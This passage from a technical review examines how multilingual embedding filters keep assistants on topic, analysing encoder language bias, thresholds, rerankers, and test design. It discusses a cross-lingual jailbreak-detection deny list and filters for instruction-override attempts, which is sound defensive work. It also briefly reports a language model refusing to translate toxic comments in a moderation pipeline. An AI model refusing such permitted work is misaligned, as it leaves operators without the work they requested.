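| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.721 → 0.725 | 0.691 → 0.698 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 → 0.717 | 0.684 → 0.689 |

Multilingual-e5-large gained 0.104 in nDCG and no other encoder gained more than 0.015, so the size of the same-language preference depends heavily on the encoder. The contrast was even greater with Chinese queries on Belebele, where multilingual-e5-large rose from 0.321 to 0.825 and BGE-M3 from 0.824 to 0.831. Subtracting one fixed vector per language recovered most of the performance multilingual-e5-large had lost, which is further evidence that its problem with Chinese is mainly a score shift.

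A good result with English queries is weak evidence of good results in other languages. Before any correction, gte-Qwen2 scored 0.904 on Belebele with English queries and 0.875 with Chinese, but 0.658 with Vietnamese and 0.512 with Hindi. The correction raised the Vietnamese score to 0.851 but the Hindi score only to 0.643. The Hindi embeddings may therefore also have lost separation, which subtraction can't restore.

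It is also possible to subtract too much. With English queries, Jang and colleagues got the best results from multilingual-e5-large by subtracting only 60% of the average difference, and from the other encoders by subtracting all of it. They chose these fractions on the same collections they report, so the gains may be slightly overstated, but every fraction they tried beat no correction. They also tested an older method, which subtracts each language's average embedding from both queries and documents. It raised multilingual-e5-large's score to 0.721 but lowered BGE-M3's from 0.715 to 0.703. For an encoder with little same-language preference, such a correction may do more harm than good.

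Collections of translations probably exaggerate the benefit, because few real collections contain every passage in ten languages. Jang and colleagues also tested English queries on Chinese and Russian documents that were not translations of one another. The average over the six encoders rose only from 0.473 to 0.484, and multilingual-e5-large again gained the most, from 0.409 to 0.448. When a program identified each document's language correctly only half the time, multilingual-e5-large still reached 0.421.

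### Encoders and their training

Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, compared five multilingual encoders on queries that each had only one correct document, usually in another language. One of their collections, based on the mMARCO search data, had 7,433 documents spread evenly over 14 languages, and no document appeared in more than one language. They measured how often the correct document ranked in the top 100 and how often the encoder retrieved documents in the query's language.

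Multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, a traditional method that matches words and so finds little in other languages. Nomic-embed-text-v2-moe, an open encoder trained for search, retrieved documents almost evenly across languages. On the mMARCO collection, it found 88.6% of the correct documents, compared with 77.5% for Multilingual-E5. On a collection of Wikipedia articles in eight languages, the figures were 82.6% and 48.3%.

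Contrastive training can greatly reduce a model's preference for documents in the query's language. Goworek and colleagues started with XLM-R, a general language model. It strongly favoured the query's language and found only 1.6% of the correct documents on mMARCO. Training it on up to 1,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages raised this to 68.0%, and training it on queries and their matching documents raised it to 77.1%. Both kinds of training also made the retrieved documents much more evenly spread across languages. Training on the meanings of single words did not help.

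The same training did little to improve Nomic, which already had good alignment. Training on sentence pairs left its mMARCO result at 88.6%, and training on queries and documents lowered it to 84.4%.

Contrastive training doesn't always remove the preference for same-language text. Multilingual-E5 still has it after plenty of such training. Most of its training pairs were not translations, and the two texts in each of these pairs were probably in the same language. Training on such pairs could make an encoder score texts as more similar when they share a language. The version of mBERT that Roy and colleagues trained on same-language pairs had the same preference.

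### Top-k rules and score cut-offs

A retrieval filter can select the $k$ highest-scoring passages, however low their scores are (a top-k rule), or every passage above a minimum score (a cut-off). The experiments above tested only rankings, but the three-part model shows how a language difference would affect each rule.

Take the earlier encoder with the large language part, where two texts score $0.7 + 0.3r$ in the same language and $0.4 + 0.3r$ in different languages. A customer reports a stolen card in Tamil. The bank has a few pages in Tamil, but its page on blocking cards exists only in English:

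| Page | Topical similarity, $r$ | Score for the Tamil query |
|---|---|---|
| Savings accounts, in Tamil | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Car loans, in Tamil | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Opening hours, in Tamil | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Blocking a stolen card, in English | 0.9 | 0.67 |

A top-3 rule returns the three Tamil pages. If the assistant may answer only from the pages it receives, it has to turn the customer away, even though the bank has the right page in English. Raising $k$ to 4 would include the English page here, but not if the bank had 50 pages in Tamil, because even a Tamil page with a topical similarity of 0 would score 0.70 and outrank it.

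A top-k rule also never returns an empty list. Even a query about lentils gets three pages, so the rule does not enforce a topic limit by itself. The language model has to detect that the pages don't answer the question.

If all four pages are in English, the card page still scores 0.67 for the Tamil query, and the others score 0.49, 0.46 and 0.43. A top-3 rule therefore returns the card page first. But if the bank uses a cut-off of 0.80, every page is removed and the assistant refuses. The same cut-off works well for English queries, because the card page scores 0.97 and the others at most 0.79.

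A separate cut-off of 0.55 for Tamil queries would solve the problem when all the pages are in English. When some are in Tamil, no single cut-off works, because any value that admits the English card page also admits all three Tamil pages.

Correcting only the stored documents, as SHIFT does, helps a top-k rule more than a cut-off. In the model, the correction turns the Tamil pages' embeddings into those of English pages. The card page then scores 0.67 against the Tamil query and the savings page scores 0.49, so the top-3 rule works, but the 0.80 cut-off still removes everything. If the bank also shifts the query's embedding towards English, the scores become 0.97 and 0.79, and both rules work.

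Jang and colleagues tested both versions with queries in many languages. For multilingual-e5-large, correcting only the documents raised the average nDCG from 0.521 to 0.695, and correcting the queries as well raised it to 0.696. Because correcting the queries barely changes the ranking results, a team that tests only rankings might skip that step and then find that its cut-off fails. Rescaling the scores for each language pair, as described earlier, would also work for both rules.

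### Rerankers

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Reranking is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate, so one might expect it to correct the encoder's preference for passages in the same language as the query.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, found that rerankers have their own language preferences. They searched Wikipedia in 13 languages, using BGE-M3 to find 50 passages for each question and a reranker to choose five. With a widely used reranker from the BGE family, most of the five passages were in English or the question's language. The paper puts the combined share of these two languages at around 60% in one place and above 70% in another.

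Some of this preference may be justified. English Wikipedia may often have the best answer, because it is the largest edition and the questions were translated from English. To check, Wang and colleagues divided the 50 passages by language, had a language model answer from each language's best passages, and kept the best answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average answer score from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100. The best answers drew on passages in many languages, including passages the reranker had ranked low. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the reranker filled the first five places with uninformative passages in the question's language and ranked the passage with the answer tenth.

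The score of 63.6 is higher than a better reranker could achieve. It was calculated by comparing several answers with the correct one and keeping the best, so part of the gain is luck. But the useful passages were clearly among the candidates.

A reranker's score is also a doubtful basis for a cut-off. It correlated only weakly with the quality of the final answer (0.13 to 0.20), although that quality also depends on the model that writes the answer. Wang and colleagues propose training rerankers to prefer passages that lead to correct answers, and report that this reduces the language bias.

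### Which document the model uses

Even when the right passage reaches the language model, the model may rely on another one. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts that appeared in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but not in the English versions. They gave eight models both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. In half the tests, they also inserted a conflicting version of the fact into the English article.

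When the articles conflicted, the models mostly followed the one in the question's language. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article 89.9% of the time when the question was in the same language, but 19.7% when the question was in English.

Ki and colleagues used three open models to test whether embedding similarity explains this, since a question is often closer to a text in its own language. For each question, they measured how much closer its embedding was to the article in its own language than to the other article, and whether the model cited the same-language article. They calculated 30 correlations between the two, one for each combination of model, language pair and question language. Only five were statistically significant, and the largest of those was 0.27, so similarity did not reliably predict which article a model would cite.

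This doesn't contradict the search experiments, where the similarity score alone determines the ranking. Ki and colleagues supplied both articles without a search, and they took the embeddings from inside chat models instead of from an encoder trained for similarity. But correcting the embeddings may not remove a separate language preference in the model that writes the answer.

The tests without a conflict are more relevant to a topic limit, because the bank's Tamil pages lack the information on the English page about stolen cards rather than contradict it. In these tests, the large commercial models found the fact almost equally often in both languages. The three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, found it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English and the fact was in the article in the other language. Ki and colleagues did not test the reverse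 case, with the fact only in English, but a strong model would probably use the English card page if the search retrieved it. But if the bank's English and Tamil pages gave different fees for a replacement card, the answer would probably depend on the customer's language, even if both pages passed the filter.

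## What tests of filters show

Similarity scores and search rankings are only indirect evidence of how well a filter works. A direct test runs queries in several languages through a finished filter and counts its mistakes. Two studies from 2026 come close to this. One tested English queries against an allow list of Japanese questions, and the other tested queries in four languages against a deny list of English prompts.

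### English queries against a Japanese allow list

Rzepka and colleagues built their export-control filter from 86 Japanese questions, such as which kinds of satellites the rules cover. To test it in English, they translated 34 off-topic Japanese questions with DeepL, a machine translation service, and checked the results by hand. The off-topic questions came from a collection that includes questions about ADHD and a telephone company's internal rules.

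The table shows how many of the 34 queries the centroid filter refused with each encoder. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true refusal rates compatible with the result:

| Encoder | Built for | Refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | many languages | 34 of 34 | 90% to 100% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | many languages | 34 of 34 | 90% to 100% |
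| bert-base-japanese | Japanese only | 34 of 34 | 90% to 100% |
| BGE-M3 | many languages | 28 of 34 | 66% to 92% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | Japanese and English | 27 of 34 | 63% to 90% |

The difference between BGE-M3 and the encoders with perfect scores is probably real, even though the intervals are wide. All the encoders were tested on the same 34 queries, and BGE-M3 did worse on six and better on none. If it were equally good, a split this one-sided would happen only about 3% of the time.

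The test's main gap is that it included no on-topic English queries, so a filter that refused every English message would also score 34 out of 34. The encoder built only for Japanese got a perfect score.

The test may favour encoders with a strong same-language preference. In search experiments by Jang and colleagues, multilingual-e5-large showed a strong preference and BGE-M3 showed very little. In this test, a close relative of multilingual-e5-large refused every English query, while BGE-M3 let six through. BGE-M3 might also accept more legitimate English questions, but the test can't show this.

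Rzepka and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the strongest multilingual encoders keep topics aligned across Japanese and English, because a perfect refusal rate is equally consistent with no alignment. The researchers also don't report how many of the 34 original Japanese questions the filter refused, so it is unclear whether the six mistakes with BGE-M3 have anything to do with English.

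Studies of other classifiers show that a refusal rate can be misleading by itself. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested models that match a query to one of several candidate requests or reject it. When the number of candidates rose from two to ten, the share of unsupported queries that one model, Laya, rejected rose from 83% to 99%, but the share of supported queries it rejected also rose, from 15.2% to 48.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), on sorting scanned documents, acknowledges that it did not measure false rejections, which the export-control test also left out. Its results therefore cannot show whether better instructions helped a model recognise unsuitable documents or just made it reject more documents.

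### Four languages against an English deny list

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a nearest-example filter with a deny list of 13,811 unsafe prompts in English. They translated safe and unsafe English test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, an open translation model. Each test set therefore had seven versions, including the English original.

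They used four test sets:

- Benchmark 1 comes from the same collection as the stored examples.
- Benchmark 2 comes from another collection of similar prompts.
- Benchmark 3 has only 200 prompts, but they are more varied.
- Benchmark 4 covers a broad range of unsafe content and is the most varied.

Unlike the export-control test, this one measured both false acceptances and false refusals, which the paper treats as false alarms.

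### Figures that contradict each other

Some of the paper's figures can't all be right, so it matters which ones to use.

One conflict in the paper is over the AUC for Benchmark 2 in Russian, translated with M2M100, which is given as 0.854 in one place and 0.985 in another. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detailed error rates support the higher figure. At one threshold, the filter catches 93.1% of the unsafe prompts with 4.6% false alarms, which requires an AUC of at least $0.931 \times 0.954 \approx 0.89$.

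The paper also gives two conflicting sets of thresholds for Benchmark 2. English needs a lower threshold (0.60) than every translation (0.70) in the first set, but a higher one (0.679, compared with 0.656 to 0.667) in the second. The false alarm rate for English is at most 0.4% at 0.60 in the first set, but 2.6% at 0.649 in the second. Lowering a deny list's threshold can't reduce false alarms, so one of these results must be wrong. The second set is more plausible because English also needs the higher threshold on the other three benchmarks.

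Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and report that it keeps false alarms very low in most cases. That fits Benchmark 2 but not Benchmark 1, where English false alarms are already 28.4% at the higher threshold of 0.725. Their table on the effect of storing fewer examples lists false alarm rates of 29% to 80% on Benchmark 1 with the full deny list. These rates match a threshold of about 0.66. For example, the table lists 69.9% caught and 29.0% false alarms for Arabic prompts translated with M2M100, close to the 71.0% and 30.4% reported at a threshold of 0.659.

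In the paper's most impressive result, the filter cut successful attacks on Benchmark 1 by an average of 96.2%. That is hard to reconcile with a low false alarm rate, because the filter catches only about a quarter of the benchmark's unsafe prompts when false alarms are near 1%.

### Score shift in the deny list

These are the more consistent figures for BGE-M3, with a separate threshold for each version of each benchmark, chosen to hold false alarms near 1%:

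| | Threshold, English | Threshold, translations | Caught, English | Caught, translations | AUC, English | AUC, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 27.2% | 23.0% to 24.7% | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.70 |
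| Benchmark 4 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

On Benchmark 1, the threshold was 0.79 for English, 0.74 to 0.75 for Russian and Chinese, and 0.73 to 0.74 for Arabic. When each language had its own threshold, the filter caught almost as many unsafe prompts in each translation as in English. Most of the difference between languages at low false alarm rates therefore comes from a shift in scores of about 0.05.

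The table on storing fewer examples shows what happens without separate thresholds. These are the rates on Benchmark 1 with the full deny list, using Google's translations:

| Language | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Russian | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Chinese | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Arabic | 83.5% | 45.8% |

The filter catches fewer unsafe prompts and raises fewer false alarms in the other languages. The three-part model predicts both results for a deny list of English examples.

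### Loss of separation in the deny list

Benchmark 2 also shows some loss of separation. Even with its own threshold, the filter missed 12% to 22% of the translated unsafe prompts, compared with 8% of the English ones. Translation quality explains part of this, since the filter caught more of Google's translations than of M2M100's in all three languages. The difference was largest in Chinese, where the filter caught 87.7% of Google's translations and 80.1% of M2M100's.

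The filter still did well on Benchmark 2 by the standard suggested earlier for the bank, which allows at most 5% false refusals and 10% false acceptances. For each version except M2M100's Arabic, which narrowly misses both limits, the paper lists a threshold that meets them. A shared threshold of about 0.625 would probably do as well for the translations, although English false alarms would rise above 2.6%. A single threshold can therefore come close to meeting this standard in four languages when the queries closely resemble the stored examples.

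On Benchmark 4, no threshold works in any language. With false alarms near 1%, the filter caught under 10% of the unsafe prompts in every language, including English. At another threshold, it caught 49.9% of the English ones, but with 29.3% false alarms. The AUC is about the same in all four languages, so language isn't the cause of the poor results, though an operator who looked only at Arabic might blame the translation. The cause is that the stored examples don't resemble much of what the filter has to catch.

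The loss of separation also depends on the encoder. With multilingual-e5-large on Benchmark 1, the filter caught 24.4% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 4.8% to 7.9% in Chinese, with false alarms held to 1% in both languages. In the search experiments, this encoder's trouble with Chinese seemed to be mainly a shift in scores. In the filter test, the trouble remained even when Chinese had its own threshold, so a correction that improves search rankings may not fix a filter.

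The threshold varied more with the kind of text than with the language. For English alone, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 across the four benchmarks, a difference of 0.13. Within any one benchmark, the thresholds for English and its translations differed by at most 0.08. Rescaling by floors and ceilings for each language pair would not remove the difference between benchmarks unless the operator also estimated floors and ceilings for each kind of text.

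These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The thresholds in the main table differ by benchmark, which suggests that they were fitted to the same prompts used to measure the error rates. All the queries in other languages are machine translations, and the four languages all have plenty of training text. The tests also cover unsafe content, which is not a topic in the ordinary sense, so the error rates may not apply to a deny list for a topic such as investment advice.

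### When English needs the lower threshold

English sometimes needs the lower threshold. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) tracked stories across Russian media outlets and the messaging service Telegram, using a multilingual encoder to decide whether two paragraphs were about the same story. To reach the precision the researchers wanted, meaning the share of accepted pairs that match, Russian pairs and a mixture of English and Russian needed a threshold of 0.8, while English needed a lower one.

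The threshold was 0.8 throughout. That is reasonable if false matches are the main concern, but it will reject some English pairs that a lower threshold would correctly accept. A bank that set a single threshold for its allow list to suit the language where the filter performs worst would reject more valid questions from customers using the other languages.

The aim differed from that of Alanova and colleagues, who held the false alarm rate fixed. Precision also depends on how common true matches are, so a higher threshold for Russian doesn't prove that unrelated Russian texts score higher. But an operator can't assume that lowering the English threshold will suit every other language.

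### Out-of-scope tests in customer service

Developers of customer-service systems have long worked on a similar problem, known as out-of-scope detection. Their systems recognise a fixed set of requests, called intents, and should detect when a query matches none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) introduced CLINC150, a widely used test with 150 intents and a separate set of out-of-scope queries. The best system at the time caught 66% of the out-of-scope queries, even after training on many examples of them.

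Newer methods are often tested on the same few datasets. *DROID* (2025), which rejects queries with a single calibrated threshold, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) both use the English datasets CLINC150, Banking77 (questions from bank customers) and StackOverflow (programming questions). *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) tests a cosine-similarity filter on off-topic prompts, but with an English encoder.

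Some of these tests are also too easy. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found that most had nothing to do with the subjects the system covered. A banking filter can refuse queries like these and still accept every question about money, including those it should refuse. To make a harder test, the researchers removed 27 of Banking77's 77 intents from the supported set and used their queries as out-of-scope examples. These queries are harder to filter out because they are also about banking and sound like the ones the system should answer.

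Multilingual tests mostly do not measure how often a system refuses unsupported requests. *MULTI3NLU++* (2022), for example, tests whether a system recognises what a customer wants and picks out the details. It uses banking and hotel requests that people translated from English into Spanish, Marathi, Turkish and Amharic. Results were weakest for languages with little training data.

*PolyRoute* comes closer to testing a topic limit, because its classifiers sort messages in 12 languages into billing, technical and "other". The "other" messages resemble off-topic queries, but only two are in Portuguese and one is in Korean. Good overall accuracy in Korean therefore shows almost nothing about whether off-topic Korean queries would be refused.

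### Shared thresholds on a classifier's confidence

Two studies of classifiers provide better evidence on whether one threshold can work for many languages. Their thresholds apply to the probability a classifier assigns to its answer, not to a similarity score, so their error rates do not transfer to a similarity filter. But the problem is the same, and both studies tested separate thresholds for different languages as a fix.

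In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained a classifier to sort news in 16 African languages by topic. It keeps every topic whose probability clears a threshold. If exactly one topic remains, the classifier assigns it, and otherwise a person decides. The goal was to keep the true topic for 90% of articles. One threshold for all languages met this goal on average, but it kept the true topic for only 77.5% of the Somali articles. With a separate threshold for each language, the share was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language.

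A separate threshold for Somali corrected the error rate but did not make the classifier better at the language, and the share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. With separate thresholds, a similar classifier that judged the sentiment of tweets sent at least 95% of those in Oromo and Tigrinya to a person. Neither language was in its training data. A topic filter that separated on-topic from off-topic queries this poorly would have to refuse nearly everything to keep the off-topic ones out.

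*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services that choose the intent of a request from 59 options. Each service received 1,000 requests in 51 languages, and a request passed only if the answer's probability was at least 0.9. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, 59% of the English requests passed, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version still passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

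Yao and colleagues then fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for 5% errors among the accepted answers. Although this equalised the error rates, the share of requests that passed was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. This gap again suggests that the scores separate correct from incorrect answers less well in the other languages.

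### Designing an adequate test

None of these studies measures both error rates of a similarity-based topic limit on queries that people wrote in several languages. An adequate test would need three kinds of query in every language. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Kind of query | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | How do I block a lost card? | accept |
| Near topic | Which shares should I buy? | refuse |
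| Off topic | How long do lentils take to cook? | refuse |

The bank should report false acceptances separately for near-topic and off-topic queries. Otherwise, it could lower its overall false acceptance rate just by testing more queries that are clearly off topic, such as questions about lentils.

Native speakers should write the queries, including romanised and mixed ones if customers write that way. In a smaller test, Yao and colleagues used requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the English translations passed 25.0 to 33.4 points more often. This gap is much larger than the one in their main test, which used translations from English. The two tests also used different languages and requests, so native writing may not be the cause of the difference, but the result shows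 that the gap isn't just a product of translating from English. Human translations of the native queries would also let the bank compare the same question in two languages.

Queries generated by a language model are a poor substitute for queries written by people. A language model wrote all the Turkish messages in *PolyRoute*, and at least two of them appear to be in English. The "other" category was the hardest to label. A second model agreed with 92% of the labels in that category, compared with 99% for billing and technical messages. Near-topic queries will probably cause similar disagreements, so two speakers of each language should label them independently and settle any differences before the test.

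The bank must set the threshold on a separate tuning set before it sees the test queries. To test the usual practice, it would tune the threshold in English and apply the same threshold to every other language. Yao and colleagues set a good example by writing down their sample, threshold and main measure before sending the first request of their main study.

Both sets of queries should come from the assistant's real traffic where possible. Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one official portion of their tweet data and tested them on another. They kept the true label for only 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets, against a target of 90%. When they mixed the two portions and split them at random, they met the target.

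The number of queries matters as much as their quality. Suppose that the filter's observed error rates in Tamil are 2% false refusals and 5% false acceptances, well within the bank's limits of 5% and 10%. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Queries of each kind | False refusals | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 300 | 0.9% to 4.3% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

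The true error rates could still exceed both limits with 100 queries of each kind, but with 300, both intervals lie within the limits. Separate results for on-topic, near-topic and off-topic queries would therefore require 900 queries per language, or 10,800 for 12 languages. The bank should also allow for the number of comparisons, because about one in 20 such intervals will miss the true rate by chance. Yao and colleagues widened their intervals so that all 50 comparisons with English would hold at once with 95% probability.

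If the English threshold fails in Tamil, the bank can find out why by tuning a new threshold on separate Tamil queries and testing it on fresh ones. It should leave some margin when tuning, because a threshold that only just meets an error limit on the tuning queries will exceed that limit on new queries about half the time. Yao and colleagues saw this even with 500 labelled requests per language. If the new threshold brings both Tamil error rates within the limits, the Tamil scores had shifted but still separated on-topic from off-topic queries.

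## What products use and how other methods compare

Vendors' documentation shows how operators are likely to set up a similarity filter, but not how well the filter works. WSO2's guide includes a topic limit for a coding assistant, with a threshold of 0.60 and an allow list of four English phrases, such as "debug this function". The default threshold is 0.65 for both allow lists and deny lists, with any supported encoder. The guide suggests adjusting the default with experience, but gives no advice about other languages.

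API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a similar filter that has no default threshold. Users must set one for each new filter because similarity scores from different encoders aren't comparable. The guide's example limits the topics of a shop's support assistant with three approved questions and a threshold of 0.3, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

WSO2's sample configuration uses the same encoder with a threshold about twice as high. In API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, support requests scored between 0.309 and 0.574 against the shop's list, and off-topic requests scored at most 0.180. WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would refuse all of these support requests, even in English. API7's own threshold leaves little room for lower scores in other languages, since a drop of 0.01 would block the lowest-scoring support request.

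OpenAI sells encoders, but its off-topic check, *Off Topic Prompts*, uses a language model instead. The operator describes the assistant's business in a sentence or two, and the model judges whether each message fits the description. The sample configuration uses GPT-5 and triggers the check at a confidence of 0.7 or higher. The operator doesn't need to supply examples in any language, but the threshold is still fixed. Yao and colleagues found that correct answers in other languages cleared such a threshold less often than correct answers in English.

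### Audits of live assistants

No published audit appears to compare how well a live single-subject assistant, such as a bank's, stays on topic in different languages. The closest evidence concerns elections, a topic that Microsoft and Google blocked in their general chatbots in 2024.

*Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, tested Microsoft's Copilot with prompts about the EU elections in several languages. Copilot refused 90% of the English prompts, 80% of the Polish, 74% of the Italian and 72% of the French, but only 28% of the German and less than 30% of the Romanian, Swedish, Greek and Dutch. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the prompts overall.

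Microsoft has not disclosed how Copilot's block works. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, infer from the code of Copilot's web page that a separate layer, added in May 2024, stops the answer. A similarity filter with an English deny list would, like Copilot's block, miss more prompts in other languages. But it doesn't explain the differences between those languages well, because German is closely related to English and has plenty of training text, yet Copilot blocked far fewer German prompts than Polish ones. Keyword lists of uneven quality could explain the pattern at least as well.

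Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* also found that Copilot's restriction was incomplete across languages. The gap in German later narrowed. AlgorithmWatch reports that its work made Copilot's election safeguards in German substantially more reliable, and Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that Copilot and Gemini declined questions about the electoral process in German and English.

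### Evidence about harm and evidence about topics

Several other methods could replace or improve a similarity filter, but most of the multilingual evidence about them concerns harmful content:

| Method | Extra work for each query | Main multilingual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in every language | almost none | mostly harmful content, in English and Chinese |
| A threshold for each language | identifying the language | news topics and customer requests, with classifiers |
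| Translating the query first | one translation | harmful content, 17 languages |
| A trained safety classifier | from almost none to running a small model | harmful content, up to 53 languages |
| A trained off-topic classifier | running a small model | little, as the tests were mainly in English |
| A language model as judge | one call to a language model | topics, in English, Chinese and Hindi |

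Recognising harm is usually harder than recognising a topic. Whether a sentence is abusive can depend on slang, tone and local taboos, which translations and encoders often lose. A question about a stolen card remains recognisable as long as the mention of the card is preserved. Error rates from harm studies are therefore probably higher than a topic filter's would be on queries that are clearly on or off topic.

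Accuracy figures from harm detection may not be too low for near-topic queries, since telling "Which shares should I buy?" from "Can I hold shares in my account?" requires working out what the user wants, as harm detection often does. The training data also differs, because harm is similar enough across products for developers to train a classifier once on a large shared collection, while every operator sets a different topic limit. A finding that a method detects harm less accurately in Hausa than in English probably carries over to topic limits, but the exact accuracy does not.

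### Examples in every language

API7 advises operators to write deny examples in the languages their callers use. On 1 September 2026 it tested this advice with five encoders and 250 short texts, half in English and half in Chinese. The texts covered weapons, drugs, attempts to override the model's instructions, requests for personal data, and mentions of competitors. Only the last is a topic in the ordinary sense. Each subject had a deny list of four examples in each language.

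The table gives the median score, against an English list, of the English requests that the filter should block. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the median was for Chinese requests:

| Encoder | Median for English requests | Change for Chinese requests, English list | Change for Chinese requests, Chinese list |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.487 | −0.109 | −0.024 |
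| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.664 | −0.107 | −0.004 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.448 | −0.086 | +0.016 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.731 | −0.026 | +0.015 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.600 | +0.009 | +0.048 |

With three of the encoders, Chinese requests scored about 0.09 to 0.11 lower than English ones against an English list. With text-embedding-3-large, the median Chinese request scored 0.378, below the 0.43 threshold that API7 chose using English requests. An English list would therefore miss more than half of the Chinese requests. Chinese examples restored nearly all of the lost similarity.

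BGE-M3 showed no loss in performance in this test, although Alanova and colleagues found that it needed lower thresholds for Chinese than for English. Language may matter more for close matches. An exact copy of an example scores 1, and its translation scores well below that. A loosely related request already has a lower score, so translation has less room to reduce it.

API7 gives these medians only for requests that the filter should block, so they don't show whether harmless Chinese requests also score higher against a Chinese list. In the three-part model, harmless Chinese requests do score higher, but only up to the level of harmless English requests, so the English threshold would still work.

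Translated examples don't help with requests that resemble no example in any language. In English, every encoder caught all the close paraphrases at its own threshold. When requests had the same aim but unrelated wording, four of the five encoders caught only 13% to 40% of them. With those four, 44% to 57% of the requests that should be blocked scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless request on a related subject. An operator therefore needs varied examples as well as examples in several languages.

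Each check takes little computation. API7's software stores the examples' embeddings, so a check normally needs only one embedding request, however long the list is. Most of the work is in writing the examples. Thirty questions in 12 languages make 360 texts, and a native speaker should check each one.

An allow list also needs to handle small talk. API7's filter judges each message in a conversation separately, and "ok, thanks" doesn't resemble any support question, so it can cause a refusal. The operator would have to lower the threshold or add pleasantries to the list, and adding them in English alone might not help customers who write in Tamil.

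### A threshold for each language

Using a separate threshold for each language can correct a shift in similarity scores without new examples, but the filter must first identify the language. This is easy for a long message in Tamil script, harder for romanised Tamil, and sometimes impossible for a single word.

In *Semantic caching strategy for multilingual chatbot*, a forum discussion, the developer of a travel chatbot reports that language detectors were unreliable on messages of fewer than 20 characters. Users often sent one word, such as "metro" or "parking", and "metro" is the same word in several languages. A bank would have the same trouble with "PIN" or "Visa".

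The developer also reports that rewordings of an Italian question usually scored above 0.97 against the original, while the same question in another language scored below 0.95. A threshold of 0.97 therefore kept the chatbot from reusing an answer written in the wrong language. These are one developer's informal figures, but they show that a high threshold can filter by language, which would be a fault in a topic limit.

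If the filter misidentifies a question's language, it can refuse an on-topic question or accept an off-topic one. In the earlier example with a large language part, the thresholds were 0.80 for English and 0.55 for Tamil. If the filter labels the Tamil question about a stolen card as English, it refuses the question, because the score of 0.61 is below 0.80. If it labels the English recipe question as Tamil, it accepts the question, because the score of 0.76 is above 0.55.

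The bank can reduce these mistakes by using the customer's language setting or earlier messages. When the language remains unclear, it could use the lowest threshold among the likely languages and tolerate more false acceptances, or send the query to a slower check.

### Translating the query first

An operator can also translate every query into English and then apply an English filter. This requires only one set of examples and one threshold, and a better translation system improves the filter without retuning.

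*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this approach on toxic comments in 17 languages. It compared English classifiers run on translations with other classifiers run on the original text, using AUC to measure how well each separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Translation had the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the competing classifier had not been trained on the same kind of data, but in only three of seven when it had.

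The 13 wins may slightly overstate how well translation did. For each language, the researchers took the best result from all combinations of translation system and English classifier, which gave translation more chances to do well. With one fixed classifier for both approaches, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems. It could therefore widen the gap between languages, because encoders and translation systems are often weakest in the same languages.

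When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the translator, it sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. Further training on translation reduced these refusals in every language. They probably matter less for a bank, because questions about savings accounts should rarely cause them, but questions about medicines or export controls might.

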